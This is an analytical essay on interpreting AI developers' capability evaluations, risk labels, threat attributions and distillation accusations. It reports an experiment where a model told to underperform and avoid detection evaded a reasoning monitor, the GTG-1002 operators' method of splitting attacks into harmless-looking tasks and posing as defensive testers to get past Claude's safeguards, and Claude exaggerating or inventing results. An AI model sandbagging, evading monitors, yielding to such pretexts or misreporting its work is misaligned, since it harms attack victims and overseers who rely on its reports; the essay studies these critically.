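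A developer whose case falls in the right-hand column can't tell which row applies. The tests may be so easy that a model passes whether or not it has the dangerous capability. A model that has the capability may also fail them, for example because it refuses to answer or runs out of budget.

*Bayes' rule* gives the effect of a result on the probability that the capability is present:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result if the capability is present ÷ chance of it if absent)

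Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that the model has the capability. On a good test, a model with the capability passes 95% of the time and a model without it passes 10% of the time. A pass then raises the probability to about 70%, and a failure lowers it to about 1%. On a test that is too easy, a model without the capability passes 90% of the time instead of 10%. A pass then raises the probability only to about 21%, though the published score may look just as impressive.

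A developer could truthfully write "cannot rule out" whether it put the probability of a capability at 21% or 70%, or even if it had run no tests. OpenAI had test results for Astra on 7 August and described them as strong, but readers could not tell how probable it thought Critical capability was. Intelligence agencies often attach probability ranges to words such as "likely", but OpenAI attached none.

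Statements that a capability is absent also depend on the tests. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need the Critical label in biology because it stayed below the threshold on all four of the newer tests. That is good evidence only if a Critical model would have scored higher, and OpenAI's own experiments give some reason to doubt that it would. When testers told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they do not show that it underperformed on the biology tests.

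OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so taken literally, OpenAI can never rule out a capability. But it rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical, so in practice it must decide when the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore. When OpenAI writes that it "cannot rule out" a capability, it means the doubt is too large to ignore, but it has not defined that limit.

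### Mythos 5 and the Opus risk ratings

A model can significantly help threat actors without crossing Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A model might, for example, save a weapons team months of reading and troubleshooting while the team still needs the specialist to design the weapon.

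The judgement therefore depends heavily on where Anthropic set the threshold. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, and its description of Mythos 5 sounds close to that. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised CB-2 on 26 May, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 card. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' policies, considers the revised threshold more specific and expects it to affect later assessments.

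There is a good case for the revision, because "replaces a specialist" is a clearer standard than "substantially uplifts" and Anthropic published the change. But the change means readers can't safely compare a "not crossed" result from June with one from before 26 May. "Not crossed" also doesn't mean that Mythos 5 is harmless in this area, given what Anthropic wrote about well-resourced actors.

Under Anthropic's policy, an overall risk rating covers the risk that remains after safeguards, while a threshold concerns what a model can do. The rating rose from "very low" for Opus 5 to "low" for Opus 5.5, although neither model crossed CB-2. A rating could rise because the model is more capable, because its safeguards look weaker, or because Anthropic has become less confident in its evidence. The policy defines neither "very low" nor "low", so readers can't tell from the words alone whether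 the risk grew by a tenth or tenfold. Someone who reads only the Opus 5.5 rating will probably find "low" reassuring and won't learn that it is an increase.

### The case for and against precautionary labels

The main argument for precautionary labels is that missing a dangerous capability may cost far more than adding unnecessary safeguards. If *p* is the probability that the capability is present, *L* the loss from missing it and *C* the cost of needless safeguards, then precaution is worthwhile when

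*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a dangerous capability does 50 times as much harm as a needless precaution, the developer should act at any probability above about 2%. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls on Astra 25 days before it had enough evidence for a formal designation, and the later evidence supported its concern. If it had waited for certainty, a model with Critical capabilities would have been under weaker controls for most of August.

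The same calculation shows why such a label is poor evidence that a model has the capability. A company that acts on a 2% chance will apply most of its borderline labels to models without it. This is sensible as a safety policy, but it inflates the threat when a journalist or minister treats the label as a finding. OpenAI describes its thresholds as mapping to "specific operational commitments", so the label partly records a decision about safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check that decision either. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the standard for High safeguards, that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is so vague that it could apply to any level of danger. OpenAI could avoid much of the confusion by stating separately how likely it thinks the capability is and which safeguards it will apply.

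Labels are also a bad way to compare companies. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas at CB-2 Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses and to send policymakers recommendations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's thresholds once had stronger consequences, because the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Definitions can differ even within a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy with thresholds tied to legal requirements, may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework.

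Release decisions are no better than labels for comparing models. Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) points out that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly, although the two models had similar AISI results. Anyone who judged the models by these decisions would have thought Mythos Preview far more dangerous. Labels can also hide differences between models from the same company. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both labelled Critical, although the newer model did much better against recent browser flaws.

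## From account logs to a named threat actor

Capability tests and threshold labels concern what a model could help someone do. In a threat report, a developer claims that a particular person or group tried to do it. The evidence is mostly a log of prompts and responses, along with account details such as an email address, payment method and IP address. The log doesn't show who was typing, what other tools they were using, or what happened on the victim's computers that wasn't included in the prompts and responses.

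Investigators turn this log into a published case in six steps. They flag an account, link it to others, give the cluster a designator, infer who is behind it, estimate how much the model contributed, and declare the operation disrupted. The later steps depend more and more on facts from outside the platform.

### From one account to a cluster

To flag an account, investigators need only evidence that its user broke the rules. Automated systems often detect the activity, but outsiders also send tips. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI.

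However, the person using an account may not be its owner. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, used stolen API keys for a month. These keys are passwords that let a program use a model at the owner's expense. The hacktivist's activity blended in with the owners' own traffic, so an investigator who looked only at the account would have blamed a victim. An account can also have many users. One account in Anthropic's biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

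Investigators then look for things that accounts have in common. A link is stronger evidence when fewer unrelated people could share it. Anthropic had strong evidence connecting about 70 fake news sites to one operator, because they all ran from a single deployment and the operator had registered the domains within ten weeks. In two linked Chinese surveillance cases, the users shared an exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a customer's location. This is much weaker evidence, because a VPN company sends many customers through the same address.

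The next step is to assign a designator, which consists of GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number. The number may already reflect a judgement about which country the cluster is linked to. In the September 2026 report, all numbers starting with 1 belong to clusters linked to China, those starting with 2 to clusters linked to Russia, and those starting with 3 to clusters linked to Iran.

### Inferring the actor

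"Located in China", "aligned with the Chinese state" and "sponsored by the Chinese state" are different claims. Account data may support the first, but the last requires evidence that officials paid for, ordered or directed the work, which a developer will rarely see.

Users sometimes identify themselves. The operators of three Iranian propaganda accounts hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but named their institutions and roles in conversation. Anthropic also found the institutions' branding in document footers and checked the people involved against public sources. Any one of these clues could mislead, but together they are good evidence of who ran the accounts.

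Users also lie. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes an OpenAI report of 8 October 2026 on a Russian campaign in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports about their successes, but OpenAI could not corroborate all the claims. The operators had also asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for. An investigator who believed those reports would have overestimated the campaign.

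An actor's targets are another common clue to its identity, but one of Anthropic's cases shows the limits of this evidence. The Chinese-speaking operators of GTG-10007 collected material on foreign militaries that matched state intelligence priorities, and scouted foreign government networks. Yet two of them were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. The group did its hands-on hacking only against victims in China. The operators may have had a government client, but Anthropic did not claim that they did.

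### The GTG-1002 campaign

Many of these problems came up in the dispute over GTG-1002, the subject of Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and reported in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

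The operators had built a program that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. Claude ran ordinary open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers, which the operators had connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to other software.

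A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. A person had to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic found evidence that the operators passed their access on to other teams afterwards.

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its work, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

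These errors are also a problem for the investigators, because a log in which Claude reports that it has broken into a server is poor evidence that it did. Anthropic was presumably aware of this, since it wrote that it had "validated" the successful intrusions, but it did not explain how it validated them. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation and did not describe how its staff checked that analysis.

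### A share of actions is not a share of control

The report's most quoted estimate is that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. No person can type that fast, so the pace is good evidence of automation, but it is weaker evidence that Claude was in charge, because an ordinary script can work just as fast. Anthropic says the framework tracked each attack and managed the move from one phase to the next, so some of the apparent independence may have come from a program that people wrote.

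The percentage also depends on whether work is measured by time or by approvals. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude's share is between 86% and 99% by time but zero by approvals.

Suppose an operation consists of 1,000 actions, 900 by the model and 100 by a person. Four of the person's actions are decisions: which organisation to attack, whether to break in, whether to use the stolen passwords, and which files to take. The model performs 90% of the actions, but the person can stop the operation at any of the four decisions. If the model also scans another 9,000 addresses, with one command for each, its share rises to 99%, but the person has as much control as before.

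Claude's share of the work also depends on when the counting starts. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had to do it. If, for example, they spent 300 hours building it and the campaign then took 100 hours of work, 90 of them Claude's, Claude would have done 90% of the campaign but only 22.5% of the whole project.

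Even so, the operators may not have been fully in control. Someone who approves a long list of findings in two minutes may not understand any of them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic observed that criminals who used AI for data theft often did not understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the model.

A better measure of control would be how often the operators refused or changed what Claude proposed. For example, their approval shaped the campaign if they rejected 20 of 30 proposed break-ins, but was a formality if they accepted all 30. Anthropic did not publish this count. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the operators' commands, which included "don't continue" and a question about whether Claude was sure, so the operators seem to have overruled Claude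 at least sometimes.

### Objections to the report

Critics objected most to the report's lack of indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) also quotes his suspicion that Anthropic left the indicators out to avoid being challenged. According to The Stack, a hacking specialist known as djnn similarly complained that a threat report should help other people find the attacker on their own networks, but this one had no domain names, file fingerprints or names of tools.

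Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. There can be good reasons to withhold indicators, since publishing them shows the attacker what investigators know and may identify victims. But everyone else is then unable to check the story, and Anthropic didn't answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information. Beaumont is right that the lack of public technical information was a serious gap, though it doesn't show that Anthropic invented or exaggerated the campaign.

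The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity had high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388 was using language models, though it acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this. It published indicators and explained its reasons, which included the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from the attacks. Anthropic could see that use directly but had to infer much of the attack, so a joint report by two such companies on one campaign would probably be more convincing than a report from either alone.

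In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubts that models give attackers what they want 90% of the time while frustrating everyone else. He also wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. That request is reasonable, but he misreads the 80–90% figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it carried out successfully. The attackers also got false results, and they broke into only a few of their targets.

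Ars Technica asked what good the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. That depends on the resources each attempt takes. If automation lets a group attack three times as many targets at half the success rate, it still gets 1.5 times as many victims. Anthropic didn't publish the resources used or estimate how the same people would have done without Claude. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said readers still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

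The attribution had even less support. Anthropic's full report states Chinese state sponsorship as fact, without giving evidence or a confidence level, though The Stack quotes the company as having "high confidence" in it. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking. Klein later told CyberScoop that the attribution rested partly on overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and on targets that would have suited the Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he couldn't disclose everything.

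Overlapping infrastructure can be strong evidence if only one group uses it, but outsiders don't have the details to judge that. The working hours are weak evidence. Suppose 90% of state hackers keep office hours and 60% of hackers at private companies do. By Bayes' rule, office hours then multiply the odds that the hackers work for a state rather than a private company by only 1.5. The holiday adds little, because someone who keeps office hours in China will probably also take Chinese holidays.

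Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build its own. She suggested that the hackers wanted the publicity. The evidence could fit that explanation, but it would look the same if the hackers were careless and simply wanted a good tool.

### What has changed since 2025

Later evidence makes the technical part of the story more plausible. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of actor it had investigated now ran operations this way, and that anyone could download public frameworks that do much of the same work. GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist, got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Those were political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, which are probably easier to attack than large technology companies. AISI's tests showed that Mythos Preview could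 complete a long simulated attack, although that model is newer than any GTG-1002 could have used. None of this tests the 80–90% estimate, and much of it comes from Anthropic.

The case for state sponsorship looks slightly weaker. In 2025 Anthropic described the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which many readers would take as a sign of a state. It now thinks sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI gives small groups similar abilities. It also now calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored" and does not explain the softer wording. However, its 2026 report includes several cases of Chinese police and security officials using Claude, which somewhat weakens Saade's objection.

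### The September 2026 attributions

Anthropic's September 2026 report deals with some of the earlier criticism. It gives indicators for many of its cases and is often clearer about what the investigators don't know.

| Case | Who was behind it, according to the developer | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Which state body, and most of the evidence |
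| GTG-20006 | An actor that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard | How confident Anthropic is |
| GTG-17001 | Someone in China associated with a defence manufacturer | The specific person or company |
| GTG-27005 | A small team of freelancers in Russia, not a state entity | Whether the state funded them |
| OpenAI's Latin American case | Accounts that OpenAI traced to Russia | Who ultimately ran them |

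GTG-20006 spied on Ukrainian and European government and defence organisations and stole drone technology. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian state espionage, based on a Russian-speaking operator, the choice of targets and the methods. It called this attribution "consistent with" public reporting, which means only that the evidence doesn't conflict with earlier reports. That would also be true if a different Russian group had similar targets. A later author could also cite Anthropic as independent confirmation of those reports, even though its judgement may have rested partly on them.

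Some outside evidence exists. Anthropic named several pieces of the actor's malware, which other companies can look for. The actor had also redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to malicious pages, a method Microsoft had described in a July 2026 report under the name CaptiveCrunch. The report supports Anthropic's description of the technique, but a shared technique does not by itself identify the group.

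Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations across the actor's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, but CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reported that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. CyberScoop's article on GTG-1002 had made a similar mistake by describing the 30 targets as breaches.

The user behind GTG-17001 wanted to sell an anti-torpedo system to the Chinese navy. Posing as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, the user had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic judged that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer but could not attribute the work to a specific entity. It was sensible to stop there, because the contents of a proposal are much better evidence of its intended buyer than of the user's identity.

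Members of GTG-27005 used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested parts of the software on real circuit boards and claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two other Russian bodies. Anthropic could not verify the funding and concluded that they were freelancers with ties to a regional university. Of the nine accounts it linked to the group, eight had done only ordinary freelance work. Reporting that the Russian military was building autonomous weapons through nine Claude accounts would have overstated the evidence.

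Anthropic also graded its confidence in some of the surveillance cases, but a grade may apply to only part of an attribution. In one operation against Uyghurs in Syria, it had low confidence that the actor was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state body. It stated without a grade that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government, so it would be wrong to report this as "low confidence in the link to China".

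OpenAI often says where accounts come from but not who directs them. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes accounts "likely originating from China" and "apparent" covert operations. The wording of the title is less careful, since many readers will take "PRC-linked" to mean a link to the Chinese government. CNA noted that OpenAI's October report on Russia and Iran did not identify the ultimate operators or disclose the number of accounts. This approach avoids accusing the wrong organisation but gives outsiders less to check.

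### Estimating uplift in a real operation

Klein estimated that GTG-1002's work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. This is more useful than the percentage of actions done by AI, but to judge how much AI helped, readers would also need to know how many people took part and how long they spent on the framework. The gain would be fivefold at most if two operators did the work of ten, and small if eight people worked behind the scenes.

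The most convincing gain for GTG-20006 is in speed. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concluded that attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace their tools faster than defenders can block them. It gave no figures for how quickly the group replaced detected malware before and after it adopted AI, but security companies that have followed the group for years might be able to supply them.

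Actors also differ in what they would have achieved without AI. An established espionage group would probably have attacked Ukrainian ministries anyway, so AI may have changed only the speed and number of its attacks. A lone hacktivist might have achieved almost nothing without it. For GTG-17001, Anthropic wrote that Claude shortened the drafting and review of the proposal, but Anthropic did not estimate by how much. For GTG-27005, it rated how close the drone systems were to working, which includes any progress the team could have made without AI.

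A serious result also doesn't imply that AI contributed much. Anthropic acknowledged that people directed every step in several of the worst intrusions it reported. OpenAI's Latin American case is an even clearer example. OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads on six levels, and had never disrupted a campaign rated so high. Yet the operators used AI mainly to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, and OpenAI's models did not produce all of the content that reached the media. The rating measures the reach of the whole campaign, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the impact of ChatGPT.

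OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) makes this mistake less likely by using separate sections for the actor, the AI activity, the activity without AI, and the impact. OpenAI's evidence on cyberattacks has been less dramatic than Anthropic's. A month before the GTG-1002 report, OpenAI described actors who added AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. Both companies could be right, since they see different users.

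### What "disrupted" means

In the weapons section of its September report, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". Anthropic can know that it banned those accounts, but it often doesn't follow that the operation shut down, as some of the same report's cases show. A consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, and the platform runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban had no effect on it. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and the developer of a platform in the biology cases regained access within days of a ban.

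The same doubt applies to GTG-1002. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude creates a hidden account in the victim's system so the attackers can return. Banning the attackers from Claude does not remove that account, and other teams may have had access by then. Only the victims could have determined whether the intruders were gone.

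## Naming people, companies, countries and machines

Anthropic could ban the accounts behind GTG-1002 without telling anyone whose they were. Investigators decide separately whether to publish a name, and whether to give just a number or identify an online handle, a company or a government. A more revealing name usually makes a finding more useful, but it also makes a mistake more harmful.

Naming has several uses. Two security firms that call a group by the same name can combine what they know about it. Governments can't impose sanctions on an unnamed party. Attackers who expect exposure may hold back, though it is hard to know how often because nobody records abandoned attacks. Naming also lets other people ask questions. In September 2026 Anthropic accused two Chinese AI developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. If it had written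 only "two Chinese companies", those customers wouldn't have known whether it meant the company they used.

A name can also distort an otherwise sound finding. An innocent party may get the blame. A vivid name may make a gang seem glamorous, and readers may take a hacker's nationality to mean that a government gave the orders. Naming one culprit can also make a weakness that many organisations share look like that culprit's work, so that removing the culprit seems like a solution.

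Anthropic often identifies individuals only by their handles. It published "JackPoterz", the handle of one operator in GTG-20006, and three aliases of a French-speaking data thief. Other investigators can search for these, but people share, sell and copy handles, so a match is only a lead. Anthropic did not name the scientists in its biology cases or claim that they intended harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

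### Code names for groups

Each security company has its own convention for naming threat actors. CrowdStrike uses an animal for the country it holds responsible, such as a bear for Russia or a panda for China. Microsoft uses weather terms, such as Blizzard for Russia and Typhoon for China. Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* lists four names for a single espionage group: APT29 (Mandiant), Cozy Bear (CrowdStrike), Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft) and Cloaked Ursa (Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks). GTG-20006 is a fifth name for this group if Anthropic has identified it correctly.

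Some names for threat actors include a judgement about which country is behind the group. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups it attributes to China, so anyone who writes "Volt Typhoon" repeats that attribution, even in a sentence about something else. Microsoft would have to rename the group if it changed the attribution. Anthropic's GTG numbers also depend on the country, but few readers know which numbers stand for which country.

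In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that they were matching up their names for threat actors. CrowdStrike (2025) hoped this would reduce confusion and help defenders respond faster. Both companies kept their own naming systems and made a table to translate between them, which CrowdStrike calls a "Rosetta Stone".

*Call Them What They Are*, a Just Security essay by former officials, welcomes the table, which by then covered more than 80 groups, but asks for a single public naming system. It argues that names like Fancy Bear are good marketing for the company that coined them and make dangerous people sound like comic-book characters. It prefers "Russian military intelligence" or, if a memorable name is needed, "Weak Weasel". Its best example is a pair of names that cause confusion. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound closely related, but Salt Typhoon spies on telecommunications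 companies while Volt Typhoon prepares to disrupt American infrastructure, and defenders need a different response to each.

The essay also criticises a newspaper headline that blamed Scattered Spider and DragonForce for the 2025 attack on the British retailer M&S when nobody yet knew whether the criminals were Scattered Spider. Loose criminal groups are especially hard to name accurately. Anthropic's heading for GTG-50014 ties the case to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money. In the text, Anthropic calls the operators "suspected" affiliates who seemed to use their own tools and workflows, but judges from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to the same operation. Similar approaches and objectives are fairly weak evidence of a shared organisation, because many unconnected criminals steal data and demand money, and some might borrow a famous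 name to frighten victims into paying.

Sophos (2025), another security company, says rival names have causes other than branding. Companies see different activity, so they may be naming different things. Suppose one company records 60 intrusions by a group it calls A, another records 50 by a group it calls B, and 20 intrusions appear on both lists. Anyone who treats A and B as the same group will credit it with 90 intrusions, though only 20 connect the two. If a separate team carried out the other 30 on B's list, A will be wrongly blamed for them.

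This makes a universal naming system harder to achieve than the former officials suggest. They compare it to NATO's standard names for aircraft. Analysts can agree on what counts as one type of aircraft, but hacking groups split, merge and change their methods.

In an August 2025 advisory, the US cyber defence agency attributed activity to Chinese state-sponsored actors, then noted that it "overlaps with" industry reporting on Salt Typhoon and several other named groups (CISA, 2025). This is a sensible compromise because readers learn whom the agencies hold responsible and can look up the older reports, without being told that all the names refer to exactly the same people.

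The former officials also want governments to name the country when attribution is clear. This works well when the name identifies an institution, as "Russian military intelligence" does. "Russia" alone could mean a ministry, a contractor or a student, and a report that named only the country would refer to the two undergraduates in GTG-10007 as "China".

### Companies accused of copying Claude

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

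Anthropic had high confidence in each attribution, based on IP addresses, infrastructure, request metadata and, in some cases, what industry partners had seen on their own platforms. Most persuasively, it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and found that metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior staff, though it published no names. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

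It is unlikely that a few employees acted without their company's approval, because the operations involved millions of requests that someone had to pay for. The bigger problem is that outsiders must take the details on trust. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post contains only totals, descriptions of the evidence and one approximate prompt, not the underlying records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

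In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators accusing Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September, it was accusing seven Chinese companies and had raised its figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million between May and July. The two periods overlap, so readers can't tell how much of the increase was new traffic and how much was older traffic that Anthropic later traced to Alibaba.

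The September totals are also hard to compare with each other because they cover very different periods. Dividing each total by the number of days gives a different ranking:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
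| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax.

An exchange is one request and its response, and isn't necessarily training data. Anthropic calls all these totals "distillation attacks", but its own descriptions include several other activities. It says Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already extracted, and Alibaba also used Claude to build its research infrastructure. It also says Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model, and saved at least some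 of those answers for training. The accusation that Moonshot passed off Claude as its own model is serious, but separate from the accusation of distillation.

The accused companies often reach Claude through resellers, who run thousands of accounts for many customers. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing every request from those accounts to Alibaba would mean blaming it for its competitors' traffic. Anthropic evidently noticed this, but it didn't explain how it divided such traffic in its totals.

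Anthropic's claims about intent are weaker than its claims about traffic. It suggested that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of a model to collect developers' conversations and use them to distil Claude, because most of the activity began as the trial was ending. But companies offer free trials for many reasons, and Xiaomi could have thought of using the conversations only after it offered the trial. Anthropic also inferred that MiniMax had set up a reselling business through a shell company to collect exchanges, since the business sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. MiniMax may have wanted the income instead, or as well.

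### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

The US government made a more specific accusation in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released about a week earlier. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, he said the government had information that Moonshot had, among other things, built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

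Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, but a weaker one against the claim that it used some of them, because developers can refine a nearly finished model on a relatively small set of examples. Anthropic had also published Fable 5's system card in early June, so Moonshot may have had more time than Xian suggested.

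The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This is decent evidence that K3's training data contained text from Claude, because a model could easily pick up the habit by training on Claude's outputs. But it would do so whether Moonshot had extracted those outputs, bought them from a reseller or collected them from public web pages. The habit also doesn't indicate which Claude model produced them, so it provides almost no evidence about Fable.

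The evidence Anthropic has published supports the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude, but not that it distilled Fable. The Moonshot case in Anthropic's September report mentions Opus but not Fable, and Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case in the report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. That case appears to be Zhipu's, since Zhipu tried to target Fable and gave up. The government may have other evidence.

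### Replies, rivals and the word "theft"

China's Ministry of Commerce has responded to the accusations more fully than the companies have. In July it said they reflected a double standard and were made without "any actual evidence", according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In the same statement, it pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases and claimed that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September the ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique.

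The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, and Anthropic agrees. But neither statement mentions fake accounts, stolen credit cards or secretly forwarded customers, which distinguish Anthropic's accusation from ordinary practice. A US company doesn't need a fake account to train on the outputs of a Chinese model that anyone may download.

Anthropic competes with every company it accused. In its February post, it argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress depended in significant part on American models, and that distillation strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. In its June letter, it asked Congress to close loopholes in those restrictions and penalise the companies responsible. Fortune (2026) linked the dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's competitive edge and its prospects as a public company. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent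 checks, but it isn't evidence that the accusations are false, and only Anthropic and its partners have the logs.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use, as Music Business Worldwide notes. The publishers could make the same complaint about Anthropic that Anthropic makes about Alibaba. That makes "theft" an awkward word for using someone else's text as training data, though it doesn't affect who sent the requests to Claude.

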